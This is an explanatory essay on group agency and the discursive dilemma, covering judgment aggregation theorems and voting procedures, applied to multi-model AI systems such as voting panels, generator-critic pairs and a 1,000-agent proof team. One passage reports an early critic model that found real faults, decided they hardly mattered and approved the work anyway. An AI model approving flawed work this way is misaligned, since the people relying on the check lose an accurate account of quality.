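# Group agency, the discursive dilemma and AI systems made of several models

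## Agents, groups and systems built from several models

Group agency is the capacity of an organised collective, such as a company, a court or a state, to hold beliefs and goals and act on them as an agent in its own right. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential account of it. Their account concerns human organisations, but engineers now also build AI systems from several models that vote, criticise one another or divide up a task. Both raise the question of whether the whole can have a goal that none of its parts has.

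In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argued that groups such as companies, churches and states can be genuine agents that exist in addition to the people who compose them, rather than collections of people that only appear unified. They concluded that law, morality and social science have to take group agents into account. Some earlier defences had made the idea seem mysterious, and to avoid this they used social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine votes and judgments. Much of their theory is an attempt to uphold two claims together, which List sets out in *Group agency and social ontology*, a short summary of the project. The first is that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and goals to groups. The second is that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, in that a group acts only through what its members do, under the rules that organise them.

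### What makes something an agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that meets at least three conditions. It has states that represent the world as being a certain way, which serve as its beliefs. It also has what List calls motivational states, which specify how it would have the world be and serve as its desires or goals. And it can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. List's example is a person who goes to the kitchen because they both want tea and believe there is some there.

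An animal or a robot can meet the three conditions for agency without the hopes, fears and capacity for moral reasoning that human beings also have. The 2011 book introduces agency with the example of a robot, and Pettit (2023) returns to it in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot scans a table top, finds any bottle or cup that has fallen over, and stands it upright. Bottles differ in size, shape and distance, so it has to register each situation and adjust its movements. Pettit contrasts it with a sunflower, which he does not count as an agent. The sunflower reliably turns towards the sun but copes with no variation more serious than the sun's angle. An agent only has to succeed reliably in normal conditions, so the robot still counts as one if it sometimes misjudges where a bottle is in bad lighting or knocks a cup off the edge.

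### Crowds, joint action and group agents

A group agent is an organised collective that is itself an intentional agent, beyond the agency of its members. Most collections of people are not group agents. List's plainest example is the set of pedestrians who happen to be on a street at a given moment. Once we have explained where each of them is going, a "goal of the pedestrians" would explain nothing more.

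Workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good are harder cases, because they coordinate, bring about an effect together and may share an intention. List treats both as joint action, in which several agents act together but the agency stays with the individuals. Group agents often depend on joint action (a company can make few decisions unless its board meets, for example), but joint action alone does not make a group an agent.

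Pettit uses a rescue at sea to show what is missing. Some people on a beach see a child in danger in the water. None of them can save the child alone, so they form a human chain and succeed. The same people might instead have had a life raft on the beach, or have been hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff edge. One can guess what such helpful individuals would think of, but nothing about the group settles what it would have done. A company or a club, by contrast, has procedures for working out how to pursue its purposes as circumstances change, at least within the range of situations its founders and members have prepared it for. Pettit describes these procedures as a plan for making plans, and he and List call them the group's organisational structure.

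An organisation's members may disagree for years about its purpose. List does not count this against its agency as long as social scientists cannot explain its behaviour without ascribing beliefs and goals to it. This need to ascribe beliefs and goals is also his reason for thinking that group agents are real.

### How engineers connect models

A multi-model system is an AI system whose behaviour results from several models, or several running copies of one model, connected by fixed or learned rules. Laboratories usually call this a "multi-agent system". Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* defines it as several instances of a language model with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code. A context is the text available to a model while it works, so two copies of the same model can reach different answers if their contexts differ. "Agent" in this engineering sense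 means little more than a model that runs in a loop and can use tools such as a file editor. Whether such a model meets List's conditions is a separate question, as is whether the whole system meets them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual reasons for using more than one model: specialisation, speed through parallel work, a second agent to check the first, and abilities that only the group has. Such abilities don't require the members to have different goals. A team of surgeons can do what no surgeon can do alone, even if they all want the same thing.

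The orchestration design is the set of rules that determine which model the system calls, what input that model receives, how the system combines the outputs and what it does with the result. An invented example helps distinguish the common designs. A company learns of a flaw in its software and wants an AI system to decide whether to install a patch. The decision depends on whether the flaw is serious, whether the patch works and whether the company can tolerate the downtime.

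A router would pick the one model best suited to the question and return that model's answer. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a similar design for security work, in which a triage agent classifies each alert by severity and type, then sends serious network alerts to one investigating agent and alerts about credentials to another. If the triage agent misclassifies an alert, the system keeps running but the alert goes unhandled.

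A system with a planner divides the work. The planner might assign one worker to rate the flaw, another to test the patch and another to estimate the downtime, and then write the recommendation itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, works this way. Its main agent writes code and sends subagents to search a large codebase. Each subagent has its own context and returns only distilled findings. The drawback is that one worker's findings can reach another only through the planner, and Anthropic warns that critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

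A voting panel needs no planner. Three models could each judge the flaw, the patch and the downtime, and the majority would decide whether the company installs the patch. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property, and then voted. The panel is distinctive because its verdict comes from a vote-counting rule that doesn't evaluate the patch, rather than from a model.

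In a debate, models argue for opposing answers before a neutral judge, often another model, which decides at the end. In a similar experiment, Anthropic researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent ruled on whether each reported flaw was both new and valid, and only its ruling counted, whatever the other agents had come to believe.

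Engineers often pair a generator with a critic. The generator writes a patch, for example, and the critic tests it and either accepts it or sends it back with comments, until the critic accepts or the system reaches a limit on the number of rounds. An engineer at Anthropic built such a system for writing whole applications, with a planner that ran before the other two. The generator and critic first agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The critic then clicked through the running program as a user would, and failed any stretch of work that fell below a fixed threshold on any criterion. It took several rounds of adjustment to make the critic strict enough, because in early runs it found real faults, decided that they hardly mattered, and approved the work. In a related experiment on web design, the engineer noticed that the wording of the grading criteria also steered the generator.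 A phrase about museum quality pulled the designs towards one visual style, so part of what the two models aimed at came from a sentence written by a person who had not intended that effect.

Agents can also work together through a lasting record, such as a database or a set of files, that all of them read and write. This lets an agent build on findings from agents that stopped running long ago. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, in one shared codebase. The agents produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, which took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000 in usage fees. Shared records can also lead to what Anthropic calls a reactive loop, in which agents keep answering each other's notes without making progress.

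Systems in use often combine these designs, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributes. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) criticizes current practice for this reason, since roles, debate, voting, memory and model strength often vary at once. It also cautions that better agents do not necessarily make a better collective.

### A team of one thousand agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a large example from November 2026, in which Anthropic had 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one model, write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, and this one was written in the programming language Lean.

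The engineers imposed only one piece of structure, a hierarchy of one lead and 999 helpers. They told the lead to split the problem and hand out the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask if a task was unclear. The team started with 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from an earlier project. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine without internet access. It could reach the others only through a shared code repository and a shared database, where agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. A grader checked each proof that an agent submitted to the repository's main branch. A classifier vetted every command and file edit in advance, and an offline monitor reviewed the team's actions. The surrounding software also sent the lead 19 reminders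 of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first formal proof of the theorem, two months earlier, was seven times as long and had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. Early attempts in that project had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform that kept a shared graph of proved and unproved statements solved the problem. In the new run, the team used the general-purpose database to keep track of the work, and it served some of the functions that memory serves for a person.

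### Groups as a kind of artificial intelligence

In 2021, List argued that organisations and machines can both be goal-directed agents that are not individual human beings and that make a difference to the social world. He suggested that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, one whose hardware is social instead of electronic. This idea comes from functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that agency depends on how a system's states work together and not on what the system is made of. On this view, agency can run on biological hardware (people and animals), electronic hardware (robots) or an organisation of people. List added that groups and AI systems both have to combine inputs from different sources, stay rational as a whole and revise their beliefs as new information comes in, but he left these more technical similarities for later work.

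He also pointed out that people make up a group agent, whereas they typically only design an AI system and put it into operation. The formal results about how a group's judgments relate to those of its members therefore have no counterpart for an AI system and its makers. The models in a multi-model system, however, do resemble members, because they make up the system and do not merely cause it. If one can treat their outputs as judgments, theorems about committees apply to them with little change.

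One of Pettit's conditions, which he applies only to human groups, is that members must knowingly go along with their roles, even if they do so unwillingly. Models may not always meet this condition. A helper in the Fermat team at least had instructions that mentioned a lead and a division of labour, but a model on a voting panel may receive only a question, while software it never sees counts its answer. On Pettit's account, a model's ignorance of the whole does not in itself prevent the system from being a group agent, because he accepts that ants and bees form group agents although each insect follows its programme more or less mechanically.

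List remarked in a footnote that the large literature on multi-agent systems typically dealt with how agents interact and less with whether intentional agency emerges in the system as a whole. Some researchers have since taken up that question, including Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. The question has also become more important in practice. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to systems that outperform large human organisations.

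It is not easy to tell when a system of several models has a goal of its own and when that is only a manner of speaking. The Fermat team is an example. It is natural to say that the team was trying to prove the theorem, and List's conditions seem to fit. The database and the repository represent how things stand, the list of 60 statements specifies how they should be, and the agents' submissions bring things closer to that state. But the engineers had given the lead the same aim, so much of the work could also be described as that of a single agent with 999 assistants. Pettit raises this doubt about human groups that let one spokesperson decide everything, where an observer may see only an individual whom the others have empowered, and no group agent. A panel that decides by counting votes has no such individual, so talk of its common goal needs some other basis, and may have none.

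## The discursive dilemma and the impossibility theorem

Counting votes, which looks like the simplest way to combine several models, can produce contradictory results on connected questions even when each model's answers are consistent. Scholars of law and economics came across this problem in the 1980s while studying courts with more than one judge. It also arises well beyond courts, and under many voting rules besides majority voting.

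### The contract court

Suppose three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give this example of how the judges might vote:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
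| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the court's verdict depends on how it counts the votes. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on the contract and the breach, and the law then determines the verdict. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, so the defendant is liable. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant wins two to one. In earlier work, the same two scholars had called this discrepancy the doctrinal paradox.

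They add that in most cases the choice of procedure makes no difference. For cases where it does, Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, proposed a "metavote", in which the judges would first discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the reasoning is more important, then vote on which procedure to use. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, notes that a writer called Vacca published a similar example in an Italian journal of legal philosophy in 1921, before the problem had its current name.

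### Majorities that contradict one another

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, drew a more general lesson from the bottom row of the table. A court that took a majority vote on all three questions would hold that there was a valid contract and that the defendant breached it, but that the defendant is not liable, a combination the law rules out. Majority voting on connected questions can therefore give an inconsistent result even when every voter is consistent. This is the discursive dilemma, in which a group must either follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule a majority.

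The problem can arise whenever a group must judge a set of connected questions, called an agenda, whether or not legal doctrine is involved. A promotions committee, for example, has to judge whether a candidate is qualified, has enough experience and would work well with colleagues, and then whether to promote the candidate.

List and Pettit also give a more extreme example, set in a company that its employees own. The workers have to decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on a safety measure, perhaps a guard against electrocution. They agree to make the sacrifice if and only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Three of them vote like this:

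| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the contract court, one judge agreed with the verdict that the premises supported. Here every worker rejects the pay sacrifice, yet a majority accepts each reason for it. This can happen because a different majority accepts each premise. Workers 1 and 3 believe that the danger is serious, workers 2 and 3 that the measure is effective, and workers 1 and 2 that the loss is bearable. No worker belongs to all three majorities, so none accepts the conclusion.

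The patch case has the same structure. The company tells its panel of three models to recommend the patch if and only if the flaw is serious, the patch works and the downtime is bearable. The models answer as follows:

| | Serious flaw? | Working patch? | Bearable downtime? | Install? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
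| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An engineer who logged only the final vote would see three models agreeing not to install the patch and no sign of a problem. A log of only the three component votes would show a clear case for installing it. A report of all four results would contradict itself, even though checking each model's reasoning separately would reveal no error.

Rephrasing the questions doesn't remove the dilemma. One could instead ask the panel whether the flaw is minor, whether the patch doesn't work, and whether the downtime is unbearable, any one of which is reason enough to leave the software alone. All three models would then agree that the company should leave it alone, but each reason would have only one supporter.

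### Votes spread over time

A group rarely decides every issue on its agenda at once. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes. In June, after another majority vote, it announces that it will increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to reduce other government spending.

Suppose that all the members rule out extra borrowing. A third of them want both the tax cut and the defence spending, and accept that other spending must fall. Another third want only the tax cut, and the last third want only the defence spending. Neither of these last two groups sees any need to cut other spending. In January, two thirds of the party therefore vote for the tax cut. In June, two thirds vote for the defence spending, and in September, two thirds vote against cutting other spending. Every member has a coherent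 budget in mind, but the party has made three commitments that it can't keep together.

A multi-model system runs the same risk if a panel writes its verdicts to a shared file and later panels treat them as settled. A later majority's verdict can then be inconsistent with the earlier ones.

### The theorem of 2002

List and Pettit proved that replacing majority voting with any other rule of a certain broad kind would not avoid the problem.

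Their theorem covers any group of two or more members. The agenda must include at least two basic propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. Judgments are all or nothing, so groups that assign probabilities need separate treatment. A member's judgment set is the set of propositions on the agenda that the member accepts. An aggregation rule is a function from the members' judgment sets to one collective judgment set.

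A judgment set is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it includes either the proposition or its negation. It is consistent if it never includes both. It is deductively closed if it includes every proposition on the agenda that follows logically from the ones already in it. Consistency in this sense is weak. A set that contained only P, "if P then Q" and "not Q" would be consistent, because it doesn't include both a proposition and its negation. Deductive closure rules out such a set by requiring it to include Q, which would make it inconsistent.

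The theorem places three conditions on the aggregation rule.

Universal domain requires the rule to give a result for every logically possible combination of judgment sets, as long as each member's set is complete, consistent and deductively closed. A designer who accepts this condition wants a rule that works whatever the members think.

Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if members swap judgment sets. The result can depend on how many members accept a proposition, but not on which members do.

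Systematicity requires the collective judgment on each proposition to depend only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. Formally, the votes on a proposition form a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per member. The group must use the same function f for every proposition on the agenda to turn each such string into 1 (accept) or 0 (don't accept).

The theorem is that no aggregation rule that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity can always produce collective judgment sets that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

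Majority voting meets all three conditions on the rule. So do a two-thirds requirement, a unanimity requirement and even accepting whatever a minority accepts. Each of these rules therefore sometimes produces a collective set of judgments that is incomplete, inconsistent or not deductively closed.

### How the proof works

The proof needs only one awkward combination of judgments. For a group of three it is the contract court again, with P for the contract and Q for the breach:

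| | P | Q | P and Q | Not (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number who accept | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed, so universal domain obliges the rule to give a result here.

Systematicity means that the same function f determines the result for each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone. Anonymity means that f depends only on the number of members who accept the proposition. P, Q and "not (P and Q)" have two supporters each, so the group accepts all three or none of them.

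If the group accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well, because that follows from P and Q. The group then accepts both "P and Q" and "not (P and Q)", which is inconsistent.

Now suppose that the group accepts none of them. Since it doesn't accept "not (P and Q)", completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But P follows from "P and Q", so deductive closure requires the group to accept P, but we assumed that it doesn't. Both possibilities fail, which proves the theorem for three members.

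For a larger odd number of members, one adds members in pairs, where one member of each pair accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both. Each pair adds exactly one supporter to every column of the table, so P, Q and "not (P and Q)" still have equally many supporters, and the same argument applies.

The proof is easier for groups with an even number of members. In a group of two, suppose one member accepts both P and Q and the other accepts only P. For a group of four, we can add a member who accepts both to the table, and we can then build larger groups by adding members in pairs. "P and Q" and its negation then have equally many supporters, so the group either accepts both, which is inconsistent, or accepts neither, which is incomplete. These cases rely on a tied vote, but the proof for odd numbers shows that the theorem doesn't depend on ties.

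The proof does not assume majority voting, and it also shows how other rules fail. Under a unanimity requirement, the three-member group accepts nothing in the table and leaves every question open. Under the minority rule, it accepts both "P and Q" and "not P", which contradict each other, because each has one supporter.

List and Pettit acknowledge that few real people have judgments as orderly as the theorem assumes. A language model might also accept all three premises about the patch and still advise against installing it. This does not weaken the theorem, because a rule that must handle disorderly judgments must also handle orderly ones, and the orderly ones are enough to make it fail.

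A critic of the theorem would do better to question systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is the most controversial of the three conditions. It combines independence, which requires the collective judgment on a proposition to depend only on the votes on that proposition, with neutrality, which requires the group to use the same criterion for every proposition. In the patch case, independence means that the panel must decide whether to install the patch without using the models' votes on the flaw, the patch and the downtime, although these are the only grounds for the decision. It is far from obvious that a sensible group would want this restriction.

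### Weaker conditions and wider agendas

Researchers later tested how much of systematicity and anonymity the impossibility needs. List reports in his review that Pauly and van Hees dropped anonymity and showed that the only rules left on the same agendas are dictatorships, where the collective judgments are always those of one fixed member.

Other results identify exactly which agendas allow majority voting to produce inconsistent judgments. These are the non-simple agendas, which have a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. A set is minimally inconsistent if it is inconsistent but removing any one proposition makes it consistent. In the contract court, "there was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" form such a set. The patch case has a four-member set made up of the three premises and "don't install the patch".

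List sets out four results for groups of three or more members. All four assume universal domain and collective rationality, which here means the collective judgments are complete and consistent in the full logical sense.

| Agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Non-simple and even-number-negatable | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
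| Non-simple | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships |
| Totally blocked and even-number-negatable | Independence, unanimity preservation | Dictatorships |
| Totally blocked | Independence, unanimity preservation, monotonicity | Dictatorships |

The result in each row holds for all agendas of the stated kind and no others, so any other agenda allows at least one further rule. An inverse dictatorship always adopts the opposite of one fixed member's judgments. Monotonicity means an extra vote for an accepted proposition never leads the group to drop it. Unanimity preservation means if all members have the same judgment set, the group adopts it.

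An agenda is even-number-negatable if it has a minimally inconsistent set that one can make consistent by negating an even number of its propositions. This condition excludes very few agendas. One excluded agenda consists of P, Q, "P if and only if Q" and their negations. On that agenda, a group with an odd number of members could accept a proposition whenever an odd number of members accept it, and its judgments would always be complete and consistent. Hardly anyone would want such a rule, since one more vote for a proposition could defeat it. Monotonicity excludes the rule, so the rows with monotonicity don't need this restriction on the agenda.

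The bottom two rows replace systematicity with independence, so the group may use a different criterion for each proposition. The agenda must then be more tightly connected. An agenda is totally blocked if one can get from any proposition to any other by a chain of deductions, each of which may use other propositions from the agenda.

The contract court also shows why these theorems end in dictatorship. A set of judges is decisive if the court accepts whatever they accept and the others reject. Only judges X and Z accept that there was a contract, and only X and Y accept that there was a breach. If both pairs are decisive, the court accepts both premises and has to find the defendant liable, though only X supports that finding. If the same sets of judges are decisive on every question, X must be decisive alone. In general, if two sets of members are decisive, the members they have in common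 must be decisive too. Repeating this step shrinks the decisive sets until one member remains, who is the dictator. Majority voting fails this requirement because it makes every pair of judges decisive. Each judge would then have to be decisive alone, and the court would contradict itself whenever two judges disagreed.

The agenda of the patch case is non-simple, so the top two rows of the table apply to it, but it isn't totally blocked. One can deduce "don't install the patch" from "the flaw is not serious", but no chain of deductions leads from a negative answer to a positive one. The independence theorems therefore don't apply, and a rule can satisfy independence without a dictator. For example, the panel could answer yes to a question if all three models do and no otherwise. With the votes in the table, it would reject all three premises and the installation, which is consistent. This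 rule breaks systematicity because a yes needs three votes and a no needs only one. It also gives every model a veto, which may suit a decision where a wrong yes is much worse than a wrong no.

Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, extended these results to groups that judge only what must or may be the case, and never plain facts. They found agendas, built from a single proposition and repeated uses of "necessarily" and "possibly", on which a rule that respects unanimity and treats each proposition and its negation alike must be a dictatorship. This shows how little it takes to produce an impossibility, but the proof concerns specially constructed cyclic patterns of possibilities, so it isn't evidence about ordinary panels.

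### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

The discursive dilemma resembles a much older problem about preferences, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose our three models rank three options: install the patch tonight, install it at the weekend, or never install it. Model 1 ranks them in that order. Model 2 ranks the weekend first, never second and tonight last, while model 3 ranks never first, tonight second and the weekend last. Majorities then rank tonight above the weekend, the weekend above never, and never above tonight, so the panel's ranking is circular.

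One can rewrite these rankings as judgments on connected propositions:

| | Tonight is better than the weekend | The weekend is better than never | Tonight is better than never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

This has the same structure as the contract court case. The rule that preferences must be transitive (if tonight is better than the weekend and the weekend is better than never, then tonight is better than never) corresponds to the legal doctrine. Condorcet's cycle is therefore a special case of the discursive dilemma.

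In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem with rankings is not limited to majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Such a rule should accept every possible combination of individual rankings, and it should rank one option above another if everyone does. Its ranking of any two options should depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all these conditions.

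In a companion article, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) asked whether their theorem was just a restatement of Arrow's. They concluded that neither follows directly from the other. When they adapted their theorem to rankings, it needed stronger assumptions than Arrow's in three respects: no ties within a ranking, anonymity instead of the mere absence of a dictator, and the same criterion for every pair of options. But it didn't need the condition that the group follow its members when they all agree. Arrow's theorem can be derived from the later independence theorems. The agenda of ranking propositions for three or more options is totally blocked and even-number-negatable, and when List applies the third row of the table above to it, the result is Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties.

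Translating in the other direction is harder. One could treat each complete set of judgments as an option and ask the members to rank these options, but a member's judgments show only which option comes first. List and Pettit show that one of the two paradoxes can then occur without the other. The judges in the contract court might rank the four possible pairs of answers so that one pair beats each of the others by a majority. Their preferences would contain no cycle, but their majority judgments on the contract, the breach and liability would still be inconsistent.

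### Questions with more than two answers

So far every question has had a yes or no answer, but engineers often ask models for numbers, such as a severity score or a cost, and combine them by taking the average or the median. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that combining numbers this way leads to the same difficulty. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity (GDP per worker), its number of workers and its GDP. All three accept that GDP is the product of the other two.

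| | GDP per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 |

In each expert's estimates, productivity times employment equals GDP. But multiplying the median estimates of productivity and employment gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. The panel has in effect combined expert 3's estimate of employment with expert 1's estimate of GDP. The averages are also inconsistent here, since multiplying them gives 3,090 billion, while the average estimate of GDP is about 3,016 billion.

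Dietrich and List generalise the example in their Theorem 1. It applies to any non-simple problem, which in this setting means one where some assignment of values to three or more variables is inconsistent although any part of it would be consistent. The GDP problem qualifies. Productivity of 106 thousand, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion can't all be right, but any two of these figures can. For such problems, no aggregation rule satisfies all six of these conditions:

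- universality: the rule accepts every combination of consistent individual evaluations;
- collective rationality: the collective evaluation is always consistent;
- anonymity: the rule treats all individuals equally;
- pairwise neutrality: if the group splits into two camps, each with its own complete set of values, and one camp prevails, then it would also have prevailed if the camps had swapped sets;
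- issuewise independence: the collective value of each variable depends only on the individual estimates of that variable;
- reinforcement monotonicity: the collective evaluation does not change if another individual adopts it as their own.

The median rule violates only collective rationality. Averaging violates both collective rationality and reinforcement monotonicity. If half of a group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but it rises if someone switches from 10 to 15. The veto rule for the patch case violates pairwise neutrality, because one model voting "no" defeats two voting "yes" but would lose if the votes were reversed.

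Earlier impossibility theorems for many-valued questions covered only problems with highly structured connections. Theorem 1 applies to a wide range of realistic cases, including many where one quantity is a function of two or more others, as is common in practical estimation. Dietrich and List mention that aggregation problems arise when combining the inputs of several AI agents. For example, a system that takes the median of several models' figures for downtime per server, number of servers and total downtime could easily report a total that doesn't equal the product of the other two medians.

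The two authors think issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity are the easiest conditions to give up, and they ask why the collective estimate of GDP should ignore what the experts think about productivity and employment. But they also prove that any rule that accepts all consistent inputs without meeting these conditions will sometimes let a member pull the group's estimate towards their own by misreporting what they think.

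### How often majorities clash, and when it matters

These theorems don't imply that inconsistency is common. Universal domain requires a rule to work for every possible combination of judgments, so a single bad combination is enough for the proof. List (2012) stresses in *Judgment aggregation* that how often such combinations occur in practice is an empirical question. He expects them to be more likely in large, diverse electorates than in more homogeneous groups such as some expert panels.

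In the patch case, the chance of a contradiction depends on how likely the models are to accept each premise and whether they answer independently. Suppose that each of the three models answers each of the three premise questions by tossing a fair coin, then draws the conclusion that follows from its answers. There are 512 possible combinations of answers. In 64 of them, a majority accepts each premise. In 22 of those 64, at least two models accept all three premises, so a majority also favours installing. In the other 42, a majority accepts each premise but opposes installing, so the chance of a contradiction is about 8 percent. If each model instead answers yes to each question with a probability of three quarters, still independently, the chance rises to about 22 percent. If the models always give identical answers, it falls to zero. Copies of one model that see the same evidence may answer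 almost identically, but they could still be wrong.

Larger groups might also do better. Dietrich and List show that under the median rule, the probability of an inconsistent result can approach zero as a group grows, because the medians converge on the true values, which are consistent. This holds if members judge independently and if, for each variable, each member is more likely than not to avoid overestimating it and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it. But they call these assumptions very unrealistic, because members of real groups share evidence and influence one another. Models with similar training data have even more in common.

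In some other decisions, the clash is harmless. Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa both go by the quality of the food, but Patricia thinks the bistro is better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food, but cares only about convenience and picks the bistro because it is round the corner. If the friends voted on their reasons, quality would win as the criterion and the rib restaurant would win on quality. Yet two of the three want to go to the bistro, and it would be strange to tell them they had chosen wrongly. When a group only adds up preferences, its members' reasons need not fit together. But whether a flaw is serious or a patch works is a question of fact, and a company that relies on a panel's answers has good reason to want them to be compatible.

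Groups can still be consistent despite the theorems. The 2002 theorem shows only that no rule meeting universal domain, anonymity and systematicity together can guarantee complete and consistent judgments. List and Pettit argue that real groups cope by relaxing one requirement or another, for instance by voting only on the premises. A panel that did this in the patch case would install the patch even though all three models advised against it.

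## Decision procedures that keep a group consistent

A group can avoid the impossibility by giving up at least one of the theorem's conditions. List and Pettit sort procedures by the condition each gives up. The table applies the main procedures to the patch case, in which each of the three models rejects a different premise and all three therefore advise against installing the patch. "Open" means that the panel accepts neither the proposition nor its negation.

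| Procedure | What it gives up | Serious flaw? | Working patch? | Bearable downtime? | Install? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on everything | Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model 1 decides | Anonymity | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Vote on the premises only | Systematicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the conclusion only | Systematicity, completeness | Open | Open | Open | No |
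| Vote in sequence, downtime last | Systematicity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unanimity | Completeness | Open | Open | Open | No |
| Closest compromise | Systematicity | Tied | Tied | Tied | No |

Only one of these procedures leads the company to install the patch. The others lead it not to, but for different reasons, which affect what it does next. The company would have to rewrite a patch that doesn't work, but it could wait for a quiet weekend if the only problem is the downtime.

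### Convergence

A group can use majority voting for every question if its members never hold the combinations of views that make majority judgments inconsistent. This gives up universal domain, the requirement that the rule work whatever the members think.

In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) identified a pattern of views that keeps majority judgments consistent. A group is unidimensionally aligned if one can line up its members from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand to the left of those who reject it, or all to the right. Voters might line up from most liberal to most conservative, for example, with support turning into opposition at a different point for each proposition. The members don't have to agree on any proposition, but the same order must work for all of them.

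In an aligned group with an odd number of members, majority voting always produces the median member's judgments. The supporters of any proposition stand together at one end of the line and its opponents at the other, so whichever side has a majority must include the member in the middle. The group's judgments are consistent because the median member's are. This isn't a dictatorship, because a different member may be in the middle next time. List also proved that majority voting is the only rule that works on all aligned votes, if the rule must satisfy anonymity and systematicity and leave a question open only when there is a tie.

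The models in the patch case are not aligned. Whichever model is placed in the middle, the two on either side of it accept a premise that it rejects. Discussion can help, but only if it produces the right pattern of views. Suppose model 3 persuades model 1 that the downtime is unbearable. The models can now line up in the order 1, 3, 2, and the majority adopts model 3's view that the flaw is serious and the patch works but the downtime rules it out. Suppose instead that discussion persuades model 2 that the flaw is serious. Model 2 now accepts every premise and favours installing, but the majority still accepts all three premises and rejects the conclusion.

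Dietrich and List describe a similar condition for numerical estimates. The median rule is consistent if, for any two members, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. The three experts on GDP do not meet this condition because expert 1 gives the highest figure for productivity and the lowest for employment.

In *Collective Wisdom*, List mentions some evidence that discussion moves people's views towards such patterns, but he warns that even experts with no conflict of interest may disagree deeply. A designer who relies on convergence therefore still needs a procedure for when views don't converge.

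### Authority

A group can also let one member decide, which gives up anonymity. The group's judgments are then as consistent as that member's. All three models oppose installing the patch, so which one decides affects only the reason the panel gives.

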